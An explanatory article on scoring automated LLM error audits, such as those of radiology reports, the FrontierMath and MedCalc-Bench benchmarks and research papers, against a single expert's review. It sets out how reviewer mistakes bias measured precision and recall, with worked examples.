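# Using a second expert's review as the gold standard for automated audits

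## Automated audits and what they are scored against

An automated audit is a program that checks finished work by a person or a machine for errors. The work might be a medical report, the answer key of a test or a published proof. Today the program is usually a large language model, which reads the work and flags some items as wrong. To measure how many of the flags are right and how many errors the program missed, evaluators often have an expert, usually a senior one, review the same items. They treat the expert's review as the "gold standard" and count every departure from it as a mistake by the program.

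Radiology reports, in which radiologists write up their findings from scans, are a typical target. The text can contradict itself, for instance by placing the same lesion on the left in one paragraph and on the right in another. *Improving Radiology Report Error Detection Using a Multipass Large Language Model* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested three versions of an audit on 1,000 reports that their source database listed as free of errors. The best version used three passes. The first reduced each report to its findings, the second listed candidate errors and the third re-examined the candidates. This version flagged 88 reports. Two physicians checked each flag, and two radiologists settled the final labels. Only 14 of the 88 reports contained a real error, so about five flags in six were false alarms, and the database was wrong about at least 14 reports.

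Other audits check benchmarks, the sets of test questions that researchers use to measure AI models. If the answer key is wrong, a model can lose points for a correct answer. FrontierMath is a benchmark of several hundred very hard mathematics problems, which expert mathematicians wrote and vetted. In May 2026, a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, a web page by Epoch AI, the research group that maintains the benchmark, reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The group believed most of the flags were correct and promised a thorough human review. A month later, the changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) listed 135 corrected problems and 12 deleted ones, together 42% of the original set. These counts show that the vetted benchmark had many errors, but they don't measure the accuracy of the AI's review, because they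 don't show how many flags the human reviewers rejected or how many of the 147 bad problems they found without the AI's help.

Published research is a third target. Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *To Err Is Human*, built a checker on OpenAI's GPT-5 and ran it over 2,500 AI papers, looking only for mistakes with a clear right answer, such as a wrong formula or a miscalculated table entry. The checker flagged an average of 4.7 mistakes per paper. The researchers themselves reviewed 316 flags from 60 of the papers and upheld 263 (83%).

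None of these evaluators could measure what share of all the real errors in the work their program had caught, because they had no complete list of the errors. Kim and colleagues instead reported the number of errors found per 1,000 reports. Bianchi and colleagues planted 90 mistakes in copies of five papers and counted how many the checker caught. Litvak (2026) did much the same in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, with 100 errors planted in psychology papers.

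The list of errors is missing because anyone who had it would have corrected the work. The remaining errors got past everyone who has looked so far, and the people best able to find them are often the people who made them. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* when they wanted to test their audit of 168 benchmarks. The experts who could have listed the defects were mostly the benchmarks' own authors, who had probably overlooked the defects of interest. More ordinary checking may not solve the problem. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) describes automated audits of two benchmarks that had already gone through human review, and both still had defects. Evaluators therefore need a substitute for the list, and they usually use a second expert's review.

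### The reviewers, and three terms for what is true

The *first review* is the original work that the audit checks. It may be a report, an answer in an answer key or a label on an item in a dataset, and a person or a machine may have produced it. The *second reviewer* is the expert who later checks the same items and provides the verdicts used to score the audit. Many hospitals already have both roles. *RadCLARE*, a paper on another error detector for radiology reports, describes residents drafting reports and certified radiologists reviewing them. An evaluator could therefore score an audit of the residents' drafts against the radiologists' reviews. The second reviewer can also make mistakes. *Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance*, a multicenter evaluation of such audits, cites an estimate that even experienced radiologists miss up to 10% of subtle errors with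 clinical consequences.

Three further terms are easy to run together, and much of the trouble with this design comes from doing so.

- The *reference label* is the verdict on one item, "error" or "no error", with which evaluators compare the audit's verdict on that item.
- The *reference standard* is the procedure that produces the reference labels. It includes who reviews, what they get to see, what they count as an error and how they settle doubtful cases.
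- *Ground truth* is the fact of whether the item is wrong, whatever anybody has said about it.

In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2025) used language models to look for wrong labels in datasets that record whether a short text is consistent with a source passage. In one example, the passage described Hillary Clinton as the Democratic nominee for president in 2016, and the short text said that she was the nominee in 2016. The dataset labeled the text inconsistent, but the models gave a 98% probability that it was consistent. Two of the researchers, who saw neither the dataset's label nor the models' answer, judged it consistent. Here the dataset's label is the first review, the models' disagreement is the audit's flag, the two researchers act as the second reviewer, and the reference label is "error".

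Under that study's reference standard, an item kept its original label if the models agreed with it and otherwise got the two researchers' verdict. Reading the Clinton passage confirms that this rule gave the right result for that item. But if the original annotators and the models had made the same mistake on another item, the rule, correctly applied, would have falsely given that item the reference label "no error" without either expert looking at it.

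A reference standard also depends on choices unrelated to anyone's skill. Kim and colleagues counted typing errors as false alarms, along with every candidate error that the reviewers could not confirm from the images. A more generous rule would have upheld more of the same 88 flags without any change in the quality of the reports.

The literature does not distinguish between these terms. *The problem with the 'truth'*, a 2026 article about AI diagnosis of endometriosis, explains "ground truth" as the reference standard used to label a model's training data. The traditional standard for endometriosis is surgery, sometimes with examination of the tissue, so "ground truth" there refers to a standard that doctors know has limits.

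In their update of the *Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging (CLAIM)*, a widely used reporting checklist, Tejani, Klontzas and Gatti (2024) ask researchers to write "reference standard" instead of "ground truth" or "gold standard". They point out that "ground truth" comes from meteorology, where it meant an observation made on the ground rather than by a remote sensor, and that it suggests a certainty medical labels often lack. "Gold standard" comes from economics, and many economies no longer have one. The worry about false certainty is a good reason to drop the terms, though their history is perhaps a weak one. To address that worry, the checklist requires researchers to report how many annotators they used and how qualified these were, why they chose this standard over the alternatives, and what errors and biases it may have.

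Those who follow the advice still need a word for the fact itself, as distinct from anyone's label for it. "Ground truth" works well for this, as long as nobody applies it to an expert's verdict.

### Recall, specificity, precision and prevalence

Suppose we know which records in a set of 1,000 are wrong, and there are 100 of them. An audit flags 125 records, of which 80 are wrong and 45 are correct.

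| | Really wrong | Really correct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the audit | 80 | 45 | 125 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 855 | 875 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

*Prevalence* is the share of all items that are really wrong, here 100 of 1,000, or 10%. *Recall* is the share of the real errors that the audit finds, here 80 of 100, or 80%. *Specificity* is the share of the correct items that the audit does not flag, here 855 of 900, or 95%. *Precision* is the share of the flagged items that are really wrong, here 80 of 125, or 64%. Medical papers usually call recall "sensitivity" and precision "positive predictive value", as Fazilati, Rajabi and colleagues (2026) note in their guide to evaluating diagnostic AI in *TRIAGE*.

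Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is less useful here because a program that never flagged anything would get 90%. The audit in the table gets 935 records right, or 93.5%.

Recall and specificity are each calculated from one column of the table, so they need not change when errors become rarer. Precision uses both columns, so it falls. If the same audit, with the same recall and specificity, is run on 1,000 records with only 10 errors, it finds 8 of them and also flags 5% of the 990 correct records, or about 50. Its precision drops from 64% to about 14%. Kim and colleagues, whose best version had a precision of 16%, give the rarity of errors as the main reason audits of real radiology reports produce so many false alarms, and they object to tests on datasets with an inflated share of errors.

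High prevalence can also hide a test's weakness. Fazilati and colleagues work through a screening test on 1,000 people, 200 of whom have the disease. The test has a recall of 80%, like the audit above, but it wrongly flags 12.5% of healthy people, while the audit wrongly flags only 5% of correct records. Its precision is still 61.5%, almost as good as the audit's, because there are twice as many real cases to find. Two precision figures are therefore hard to compare without knowing the prevalence behind each.

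The scores also differ in how much work they take to measure. Measuring precision requires checking the 125 flagged records, while measuring recall requires finding the 20 errors among the 875 records that the audit passed over, which means reading all of them or a good sample. Studies that only check flags, as Kim and colleagues did, can therefore report precision but not recall. Specificity is harder to measure when the work does not divide into items. A study that flags whole radiology reports can count the reports without errors, but a study that counts individual mistakes in research papers has no obvious denominator for specificity, because nobody can say how many non-mistakes a paper contains.

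In a real evaluation the truth is not available, so the columns of the table are based on reference labels. Each mistake by the second reviewer puts a record in the wrong column, which affects all the scores.

### Agreement between reviewers

Two reviewers' verdicts can be compared even when nobody knows which are correct. Under CLAIM, authors should describe how they measured variation between annotators and within the same annotator. The simplest measure of agreement between two reviewers is the share of items on which they give the same verdict, but this share is misleadingly high when errors are rare.

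Suppose two reviewers check the same 1,000 items and each flags 50 as errors, but they have only 20 flagged items in common. Each reviewer then has 30 flags that the other lacks, and 920 items have no flag from either. The reviewers agree on 20 + 920 = 940 items, or 94%, even though each did not flag 30 of the 50 items that the other called errors.

Kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for the agreement that one would expect by chance:

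$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if each reviewer kept their own flagging rate but flagged items independently of the other. In the example, each reviewer flags 5% of the items. By chance, both would flag an item with probability 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, and both would pass it with probability 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025, so $p_e$ is 0.905. Kappa is then (0.94 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about 0.37, which means the reviewers achieved a little over a third of the agreement possible beyond chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance, and a negative value means less.

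Kappa depends on how common the flags are, much as precision depends on prevalence. If the two reviewers had each flagged 500 items, 470 of them the same, they would again have agreed on 940 of the 1,000, but chance agreement would have been only 50% and kappa 0.88. So a low kappa on a set with few errors does not by itself show that the reviewers were careless.

Krippendorff's alpha generalises the idea by dividing the observed disagreement by the disagreement expected by chance and subtracting the result from 1. This lets it handle any number of reviewers, items that some reviewers skipped, and graded scales on which small disagreements count less than large ones.

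Neither measure shows whether a reviewer is right. Some of the 20 items that both reviewers flagged may be correct, and the 920 that neither flagged may include errors that both missed.

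## How a second expert's review becomes the reference

Before an expert's opinion can serve as a reference label, evaluators have to decide which items the expert reads, what else the expert sees, and when an audit flag counts as the same error the expert found.

### From an item to a reference label

Evaluators first choose which items the expert will review. A random sample preserves the real prevalence of errors, but the expert then spends most of the time on correct work. In *Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance*, only 4.6% of the 95,582 reports from the main hospital contained an error. To compare the best model with human readers, the researchers therefore drew 300 reports from those they already knew contained errors. Evaluators can measure recall on such a set but not specificity, because it has no error-free reports.

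Some evaluators also remove difficult items. *Error Detection and Correction in Chinese Radiology Reports Using Large Language Models* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) started with 4,480 reports that had a record of later changes. It excluded controversial reports, reports with a revised diagnosis, and reports whose errors nobody could confirm without the images. This left 1,363 reports with 1,551 errors. The exclusions make the reference labels more trustworthy, but the scores apply only to undisputed errors that can be confirmed from the text alone.

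The next choice is who serves as the expert. The two radiologists who labeled the 95,582 reports had 18 and 21 years of experience. *Large Language Model-Assisted Cleaning of Report-Derived Labels* (2026) describes an audit of CT-RATE, a large dataset of chest scans with labels taken from the radiologists' reports. A radiology fellow in the sixth year of postgraduate training did the labeling for the audit, and a board-certified radiologist reviewed and finalized it. Bianchi and colleagues judged their own checker's flags, dividing the papers at random among themselves.

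Evaluators then decide what the expert sees. The two senior radiologists saw only the text of each report, without the images, the patient's records or any model's output, so their reference labels can't include errors that show only on the scan. If a report consistently describes a healthy lung and the scan shows a tumor, the reference label is "no error". Zhou and colleagues' senior radiologist also saw the errors that a junior radiologist had marked and suggestions from language models, including one model that the study later tested.

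Blinding the expert can require editing the answers first. *Evaluating a Large Language Model for Semi-Automated Versus Human-Only Data Extraction* (2026) is a protocol for a study comparing how well a human team and an AI-assisted team extract facts from clinical trial reports. A senior researcher will judge the answers without knowing which team gave them. Beforehand, a member of the AI-assisted team will delete phrases that reveal the model's use, such as a remark that it supplied a median because the mean was missing. The senior researcher may read the trial report and its related files. Other evaluators let the expert search more widely, which helps when the right answer depends on a rule that the item does not contain.

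The expert's remarks then have to become labels. The two senior radiologists sorted errors into five categories: omissions, contradictions, mix-ups of left and right, wrong words, and other errors such as wrong units. The trial protocol instead grades errors as inconsequential, minor or major. It also avoids double counting. If a team picks the wrong primary outcome, the figures it copies for that outcome will be wrong too, so only the first mistake counts. The 70 facts per trial therefore yield only 44 independent ones, or 4,400 across 100 trials.

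Finally, evaluators match the audit's findings to the expert's. This is easy when each item has a single label, but in free text the audit and the expert may describe the same error in different words or point to different sentences of a contradiction. Zhou and colleagues counted a hit when the model flagged a passage that corresponded to an error in the reference. In the comparison on 300 reports, the reader also had to assign the right category. Someone who noticed a left-right mix-up but classified it as a wrong-word error got no credit, so "recall" there partly measures classification skill.

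Software can do the matching, but it also makes mistakes. *RadMatch* (2026) presents a program that compares radiology reports finding by finding and counts the errors. On one set of chest X-ray reports, the rank correlation between its counts and the radiologists' was 0.79, close to the 0.81 between experts. For CT scans of the body, the correlation was 0.53 for all errors, compared with 0.69 between experts.

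### Four variants of the design

Evaluators can give the expert everything or only a selection, and they can show or hide the original answer. Four arrangements are common.

| Variant | What the expert reads | What evaluators can calculate |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh review of every item | Every sampled item, without the original answer | Precision, recall and specificity |
| Check of the first review | Every sampled item, with the original answer | Precision, recall and specificity |
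| Check of the audit's flags | Only the items that the audit flagged | Precision |
| Check of disagreements | Only the items on which two earlier verdicts differ | Which verdict is right more often where they differ |

In a *fresh review of every item*, the expert redoes the original task, and the reference label is "error" wherever the expert's answer differs from the first reviewer's. The CT-RATE study did this for 100 randomly chosen reports. The fellow read each report and recorded which of 18 abnormalities it mentioned, which gave 1,800 labels to compare with the dataset's.

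In a *check of the first review*, the expert reads the original answer and decides whether it is right. An evaluator who audits written reports has little choice but to use this method, because the report is what needs checking. The review of 95,582 reports was a check of this kind, and it let the researchers calculate every score for their best model, including a recall of 0.99 and a precision of 0.90. However, seeing the original answer may bias the expert toward it.

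A *check of the audit's flags*, such as Bianchi and colleagues' review of 316 flags, is much cheaper but gives only precision.

In a *check of disagreements*, the expert reads only the items on which two earlier verdicts differ. Under the trial protocol, the senior researcher's answers become the reference for every fact on which the two teams disagree. Nobody checks the facts on which they agree, so if both teams copy the same wrong number, it stays in the data. When an audit only marks labels as wrong, each flag is a disagreement with the first review, so checking the flags is the same as checking the disagreements. The two checks differ once evaluators add another set of verdicts, such as a human reader's own list of errors, because the expert then also sees some errors that the audit missed.

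A study can use several of these arrangements. In addition to 100 full reports, the CT-RATE study sampled 100 labels on which the dataset and GPT-5.4 disagreed, 50 in each direction. The fellow decided whether the report supported the dataset's label, the model's, both or neither.

### Why evaluators choose one senior expert

The first reason is the cost of human readers' time. In the comparison on 300 reports, the fastest human reader took 55.8 seconds per report. At that pace, reading all 95,582 reports once would take about 1,480 hours, and each additional reader would add another 1,480. A model is far cheaper. In *Can LLMs Reliably Annotate Bioassay Metadata to Improve Data Readiness?*, van Weesep, Tedoldi and colleagues (2026) put the cost of auditing 1,000 database records with commercial models at $3 to $9.

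Qualified reviewers are also scarce, and the most qualified are usually busy with their regular work. Senior radiologists in large Chinese hospitals already review more than 100 reports a day on average, according to *Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance*.

The remaining reason is the second expert's authority. Hospitals already let a senior radiologist overrule a junior one, so an evaluator who lets the second expert overrule the first is following accepted practice. Relying on one expert's answer also spares the evaluator from having to settle disputes, but it hides any disagreement that another expert would have revealed.

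Experience helps. The three radiologists who read the 300 reports, with 10, 6 and 3 years of experience, found and correctly classified 67%, 53% and 45% of the errors, respectively. In *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model*, residents found about half of the errors, while senior and attending radiologists found between 68.8% and 93.8%. That is a wide range among people an evaluator might accept as the expert. In a test by Zhou and colleagues with 120 errors, however, two senior radiologists found 78% on average and two junior ones found 80%, a difference well within the margin of error. All of these percentages are approximate because they depend on reference labels from other radiologists.

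A senior expert probably knows the rules of the field and can tell a real error from an odd but acceptable phrase, but may still miss slips in a long text or not know the exact definition a dataset uses. Van Weesep and colleagues asked a senior curator to classify 17 bioassays, laboratory tests of how a substance affects a biological system. One tested substances on the yeast *Candida albicans*. Its title called it cell-based, and the curator classified it that way. The official definition puts single-celled organisms under "organism". The curator had overlooked this and accepted it only after reading the models' reasoning. The curator agreed with the majority of the models on six assays immediately and on six more after seeing their evidence. Van Weesep and colleagues caution that these results reflect one expert's judgment rather than a consensus.

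### The audit of MedCalc-Bench

Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025) used several of these arrangements in one project, *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*. They audited MedCalc-Bench, a benchmark that tests whether language models can calculate medical scores from a patient's notes. One is the LACE score, which doctors use to estimate the risk of death or readmission after a hospital stay. A patient gets 4 points for a four-day stay, 3 for an emergency admission, 2 for other illnesses of moderate severity and 2 for two recent emergency visits, for a total of 11.

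The benchmark covers 55 such scores. Its makers had GPT-4 extract the relevant facts from each note, then ran a script that applied the scoring rule to produce the labels. The first review was therefore largely automated, although the makers also reviewed the 1,047 test-set labels by hand.

For the audit, Ye and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, with web search. They gave it the note, the question, the label, and the facts and rule behind the label, and told it to flag only clinically meaningful problems. They ran it five times on each label and counted the label as a likely error if at least four runs flagged it. The audit found 279 likely errors, or 26.6% of the test set. In one case, GPT-4 had apparently confused hemoglobin with albumin. In another, a script had counted part of a coma score twice. In a third, the question asked for a correction that applies to high blood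 sugar, but the patient's blood sugar was low.

One of the physicians on the team then picked seven flags from his own specialty. For each, he read the note, the question, the label and the model's criticism of the label, and he agreed with all seven flags. This is a reasonable check before spending more money, but weak evidence of precision. An audit that is right only two times in three would get a perfect result on seven randomly chosen flags about 6% of the time. These seven were not a random sample, and the physician saw the model's argument before judging them.

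Next, the researchers had the same model calculate each score again using only the note, the question, web search and a tool for running code. They again ran it five times and kept an answer if at least four runs agreed, or if three agreed and another came close. This produced new labels for 887 of the 1,047 items and left 160 unsettled. The new label agreed with the original on 601 items. On the other 286 (27.3% of the test set), it either differed from the original by more than 5% or stated that the note did not allow an answer.

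The audit and the recalculation gave similar rates, which is mildly reassuring. Ye and colleagues present this as a sanity check rather than direct validation. The rates could be similar even if the two identified different items, and the same model produced both.

In the last step, the researchers ranked the items by how far the original and new labels differed, and sampled 50 from the ranking for physicians to review. Each sampled item went to one of three physicians, depending on the type of score. In most cases the physician saw only the note and the question, and calculated the score without knowing either label. The physicians could consult medical references or answer that the score could not be calculated.

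The new labels matched the physician's answer on 37 of the 50 items (74%, 95% confidence interval 60% to 84%), and the original labels matched on 10 (20%, 95% confidence interval 11% to 33%). For most whole-number scores, an answer one point away from the physician's still counted as a match, so both labels could match on the same item. On at least three items, neither label matched.

This is good evidence that the new labels are better than the originals where the two strongly disagree. It does not measure the audit's precision, because the 50 items came from the ranking of disagreements and not from a random sample of the 279 flags. It does not measure recall either, because that would require searching for errors among the 768 labels that the audit passed.

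Suppose 250 of the 279 flags were right. If the other 768 labels contained 20 errors, the audit's recall would be 250 out of 270, or 93%. If they contained 200 errors, it would be 250 out of 450, or 56%. The physicians' answers on the 50 disputed items could be the same in both cases. Treating the recalculation as the audit would still leave recall unknown, because no physician checked the 601 items on which the two labels agreed.

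Ye and colleagues also acknowledge that the physicians may be wrong. Clinicians make calculation errors and disagree about ambiguous cases, and the study cannot measure how often because only one physician reviewed each item. The researchers would have preferred several clinicians from different institutions for each item. Any mistakes by the physicians also affect a second result, because the researchers used the same 50 answers as the main test for two trained copies of a small language model. The copy trained on the new labels scored 51.9%, and the copy trained on the original labels scored 38.4%.

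### How common single reviewers are

*A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* (Ong, Taribagil and colleagues, 2025) collected the published evidence on 36 approved AI products that analyze images of the eye. Researchers had used 167 datasets to measure the products' accuracy. One person had labeled the images in 29 datasets (17%), two people in 43, and three or more in 41. For the other 54, almost a third, the publications did not give the number. These products diagnose patients rather than audit finished work, but their evaluators also have to decide where to get reference labels.

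Most of the publications stated the labelers' profession. Many described them only as "trained graders", "experienced graders" or "experts", without giving their years of experience or familiarity with the task. In some studies with a single grader, the evaluators re-examined an image only if the AI and the grader disagreed.

Research on language models has similar gaps. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) examined 284 conference papers in which people judged longer texts written by models. Of these papers, 23% did not report the number of annotators. Among the rest, the median was three, which was also the most common number, followed by two. Only about half of the papers with more than one annotator reported how well the annotators agreed.

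Not every annotator in a study necessarily looks at each item, so a median of three annotators may be less safe than it sounds. Ye and colleagues had three physicians but only one answer per item. Mei and colleagues themselves divided their papers among five annotators without overlap, although one of the lead authors rechecked 105 of the papers.

Researchers also increasingly use human judgments to test "LLM judges", language models that grade other models' output. Mei and colleagues estimate that at EMNLP, a large conference on language technology, the share of papers in which people and LLM judges rated the same qualities rose from 4% in 2023 to 30% in 2024, then fell to 12% in 2025. They saw no obvious improvement in how these papers described the human evaluation.

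### The argument behind the scores

All these evaluations use an audit's agreement with an expert to estimate its accuracy. Let $T$ stand for whether an item is really wrong, $R$ for the reference label and $A$ for the audit's verdict, with 1 for "error" and 0 for "no error". Evaluators want to know the audit's recall, $P(A=1 \mid T=1)$, but they measure $P(A=1 \mid R=1)$, the probability that the audit flags an item the expert called wrong. Five premises support the inference from this measured probability to recall.

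1. Each item has a definite status, so that $T$ has a value.
2. The expert finds all the errors: $P(R=1 \mid T=1) = 1$.
3. What the expert flags is wrong: $P(T=1 \mid R=1) = 1$.
4. The expert's mistakes are unrelated to the audit's. Among items with the same true status, the two verdicts are independent: $P(A, R \mid T) = P(A \mid T)\,P(R \mid T)$.
5. The reviewed items represent the rest.

If the expert finds every error and flags nothing else, the reference label always equals the truth. Real experts make mistakes, so the premise about unrelated mistakes matters. It is the usual starting point for working out how expert mistakes distort the scores.

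Some items in the MedCalc-Bench audit lack a definite status. Some questions require a score without specifying the date, and the patient's condition changes over weeks of notes. For others, the answer depends on which guideline is used. To compare doses of different opioids, doctors convert them to an equivalent dose of morphine. For a patient on 100 mg of methadone a day, the equivalent is 1,200 mg under an older US guideline, which uses a factor of 12, and 470 mg under the current one, which uses 4.7. Some state guidelines still use the older factor, so either figure is defensible.

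Finding every error is hard when the expert has to search long records. *Leveraging LLMs for Structured Data Extraction from Unstructured Patient Records* (2025) reports that several apparent errors by a program turned out to be omissions or wrong labels in the experts' annotations. False alarms may be rarer in proofreading. The senior radiologists in Zhou and colleagues' test raised none on the error-free reports. False alarms are harder to rule out when the expert has to calculate an answer, as the physicians did for MedCalc-Bench.

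An expert's review may not be independent of the audit even if the expert never sees the audit's output. Ye and colleagues' instructions pointed the model to MDCalc, a popular website for medical scores, and the physicians were free to consult the same site. If a page on MDCalc contained a mistake, the model and the physicians could both repeat it, and their agreement would wrongly seem to confirm the answer.

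Whether the reviewed items represent the rest depends on how the evaluators chose them. The 60 papers behind Bianchi and colleagues' precision figure each had at least one flag that the checker rated as potentially substantive. Only 24% to 36% of the papers in their study had such a flag, depending on the venue. Precision on the other papers could be higher or lower, and the 316 reviewed flags don't show which.

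## How reviewer mistakes change measured precision and recall

If the second reviewer misses an error that the audit found, the audit's correct flag counts as a false alarm, which lowers measured precision. If the reviewer flags a correct item that the audit did not, the audit appears to have missed an error, which lowers measured recall. The effect on both scores depends on how common errors are and on whether the audit and the reviewer make the same mistakes.

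### Scores when the mistakes are unrelated

The simplest case is conditional independence, in which the audit's and the reviewer's mistakes are unrelated among items with the same true status. Let $p$ be the prevalence of errors, $r_A$ and $r_R$ the recall of the audit and the reviewer, and $f_A$ and $f_R$ their false-alarm rates, meaning the share of correct items each flags as errors (1 minus specificity).

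The audit and the reviewer both flag a share $r_A r_R$ of the real errors and a share $f_A f_R$ of the correct items. Their shared flags, as a share of all items, are therefore

$$P(A=1, R=1) = p\,r_A r_R + (1-p)\,f_A f_R$$

The measured precision is the share of items that both the audit and the reviewer flag, divided by the share that the audit flags. The measured recall is that same joint share divided by the share that the reviewer flags.

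$$\text{measured precision} = \frac{p\,r_A r_R + (1-p)\,f_A f_R}{p\,r_A + (1-p)\,f_A} \qquad \text{measured recall} = \frac{p\,r_A r_R + (1-p)\,f_A f_R}{p\,r_R + (1-p)\,f_R}$$

Take the earlier example of 1,000 records with 100 errors, in which the audit had a recall of 80%, a specificity of 95% and a precision of 64%. Suppose the reviewer has a recall of 70% and a specificity of 98%. The audit finds 80 of the errors, and the reviewer also flags 70% of those, or 56. On average they also agree on about one false alarm, because 5% × 2% of the 900 correct records is 0.9. The evaluator then sees this table:

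| | Reviewer says "error" | Reviewer says "no error" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit flags | 57 | 68 | 125 |
| Audit does not flag | 31 | 844 | 875 |
| Total | 88 | 912 | 1,000 |

Measured precision is 57 out of 125, or about 46%, and measured recall is 57 out of 88, or about 65%. Specificity falls only slightly, from 95% to 92.5%. Of the 68 apparent false alarms, 24 are real errors that the reviewer missed. Of the 31 errors that the audit apparently missed, 17 are correct records that the reviewer wrongly flagged.

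The formulas become easier to read if $q_A$ stands for the audit's true precision and $q_R$ for the reviewer's:

$$\text{measured precision} = q_A r_R + (1-q_A) f_R \qquad \text{measured recall} = q_R r_A + (1-q_R) f_A$$

The first equation describes how the reviewer treats the audit's flags, upholding most of the real errors and a few of the false alarms. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) derives an equation of the same form for people who check a model's answers, and notes that evaluators who know the checkers' error rates can solve it for the true figure.

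The second equation shows that measured recall is correct if the reviewer never raises a false alarm ($q_R = 1$), even if the reviewer finds only half of the errors. Under independence, the errors that the reviewer finds are neither easier nor harder for the audit than the rest, so they work like a random sample. Subtil, Oliveira and Pacheco (2016), in *The cost of not having a perfect reference in diagnostic accuracy studies*, prove this result about recall for medical tests. They also show that any false alarms in the reference lower measured recall if the test under evaluation is better than guessing.

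Errors in the reference can greatly lower a test's measured recall. One of their settings resembles tests for infections such as chlamydia and tuberculosis. In it, 10% of patients are infected, the new test has a true recall and specificity of 90%, and the reference has a recall of 60% and a specificity of 95%. By their formula, the new test's measured recall is about 56%.

### The score of a perfect audit

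A perfect audit of the 1,000 records would flag the 100 real errors and nothing else. The reviewer would uphold 70 of the 100 flags, so the measured precision would be 70%. The reviewer would also flag 18 correct records, which the audit would appear to have missed, so the measured recall would be 70 out of 88, or about 80%.

In general, a perfect audit's measured precision equals the reviewer's recall, and its measured recall equals the reviewer's precision. If the audit's mistakes are unrelated to the reviewer's, no audit can have a measured precision above the reviewer's recall. A measured precision of 65% could therefore come from an almost perfect audit or a mediocre one, depending on the reviewer.

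Experts often miss enough errors to noticeably lower an audit's measured precision. In the comparison on 300 radiology reports, the most experienced of the three radiologists found and correctly classified 67% of the errors. If that radiologist's list were the reference, a perfect audit would have a measured precision of about 67%.

Some evaluators estimate and publish the ceiling that label errors place on measured accuracy. *TamilEOT* (2026) presents a dataset for detecting when a Tamil speaker on the telephone has finished a turn. One listener checked 197 clips, and from these the researchers estimated that 97.1% of the test labels were right. They warn that a measured accuracy much above this would mean a model was agreeing with the labelers' mistakes. Their best model reached 86.1%, so label quality was not limiting its score. The listener was also an imperfect reference, since three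 of the 197 verdicts turned out to be wrong.

### When errors are rare

At a prevalence of 1%, the 1,000 records contain only 10 errors. The same reviewer finds 7 of them but also flags 2% of the 990 correct records, or about 20, so the reference lists about 27 records as errors. A perfect audit flags only the 10 real errors and matches 7 of the 27, so its measured recall is about 26%. Its measured precision is still 70%, because a perfect audit's measured precision depends only on the reviewer's recall.

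Measured recall can then rank audits in the wrong order. A poor audit that finds 70% of the real errors and flags 20% of the correct records would have a measured recall of about 33%. This is higher than the perfect audit's, because the poor audit happens to flag some of the records that the reviewer wrongly flagged. The perfect audit's measured recall, unlike its measured precision, isn't a strict upper limit, since an audit that flagged every record would have a measured recall of 100%.

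Chavoshi, Trivedi and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations*, simulated the problem with a language model as the labeler. Each simulated dataset had 10,000 cases. At a prevalence of 10%, they gave a perfect diagnostic model a labeler that found every real case but wrongly labeled 10% of the healthy ones. The labeler thus added 900 false cases to the 1,000 real ones, and the perfect model's measured recall fell to about 53%. (The paper's abstract attributes this figure to a labeler with a specificity of 95%, but the results section and the formula both give 90%.)

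A larger sample doesn't remove the bias caused by reviewer mistakes. Chavoshi and colleagues tested a model with a true recall of 95% at the same prevalence, using labelers with a specificity below 95%, and all 5,000 simulated evaluations per setting underestimated its recall. More data reduces random variation but not the reviewer's error rate, so a confidence interval that reflects only sample size can be narrow and still exclude the true value.

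Precision behaves differently, and unrelated mistakes can even raise it. If nearly all of an audit's flags are false alarms, the few that the reviewer wrongly upholds may outnumber the real errors that the reviewer wrongly rejects. From the equation for measured precision, this happens when

$$q_A < \frac{f_R}{f_R + 1 - r_R}$$

For the reviewer in the example, the threshold is 6.25%. An audit with a true precision of 3% would have a measured precision of about 4%. The threshold is much higher for a less careful reviewer. In *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics*, Foody (2023) works through 1,000 cases at 10% prevalence, using a classifier with 80% recall and specificity and a reference with 90% for both. The threshold in that example is 50%. The classifier's true precision is 31%, but its measured precision is 35% when the reference's mistakes are unrelated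 to the classifier's.

### When the audit and the reviewer make the same mistakes

In practice the mistakes are often related. The audit and the reviewer may both find the obvious errors and overlook the subtle ones, or both rely on the same wrong source. The biostatistician Pamela Vacek analyzed the effect of such dependence on medical tests in 1985, using covariances, which measure how far two verdicts tend to go together. Two covariances are needed here, $c_1$ for the real errors and $c_0$ for the correct items:

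$$P(A=1, R=1) = p\,(r_A r_R + c_1) + (1-p)\,(f_A f_R + c_0)$$

Both covariances are zero if the audit's mistakes are unrelated to the reviewer's. If $c_1$ is positive, the audit and the reviewer find the same errors, and miss the same errors, more often than they would if their mistakes were unrelated. If $c_0$ is positive, they raise the same false alarms more often.

Subtil and colleagues set out the limits on the covariances. The items both parties flag cannot outnumber the items either one flags, so $c_1$ is at most the smaller recall minus $r_A r_R$, and $c_0$ is at most the smaller false-alarm rate minus $f_A f_R$. In the example, these maximums are 0.70 − 0.56 = 0.14 and 0.02 − 0.001 = 0.019.

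At both maximums, the audit flags everything the reviewer flags, including the reviewer's mistakes, so all 88 of the reviewer's flags are among the audit's 125. Measured precision is 88 out of 125, or about 70%, and measured recall is 100%. Both are higher than the true values, although neither the audit's accuracy nor the reviewer's has changed.

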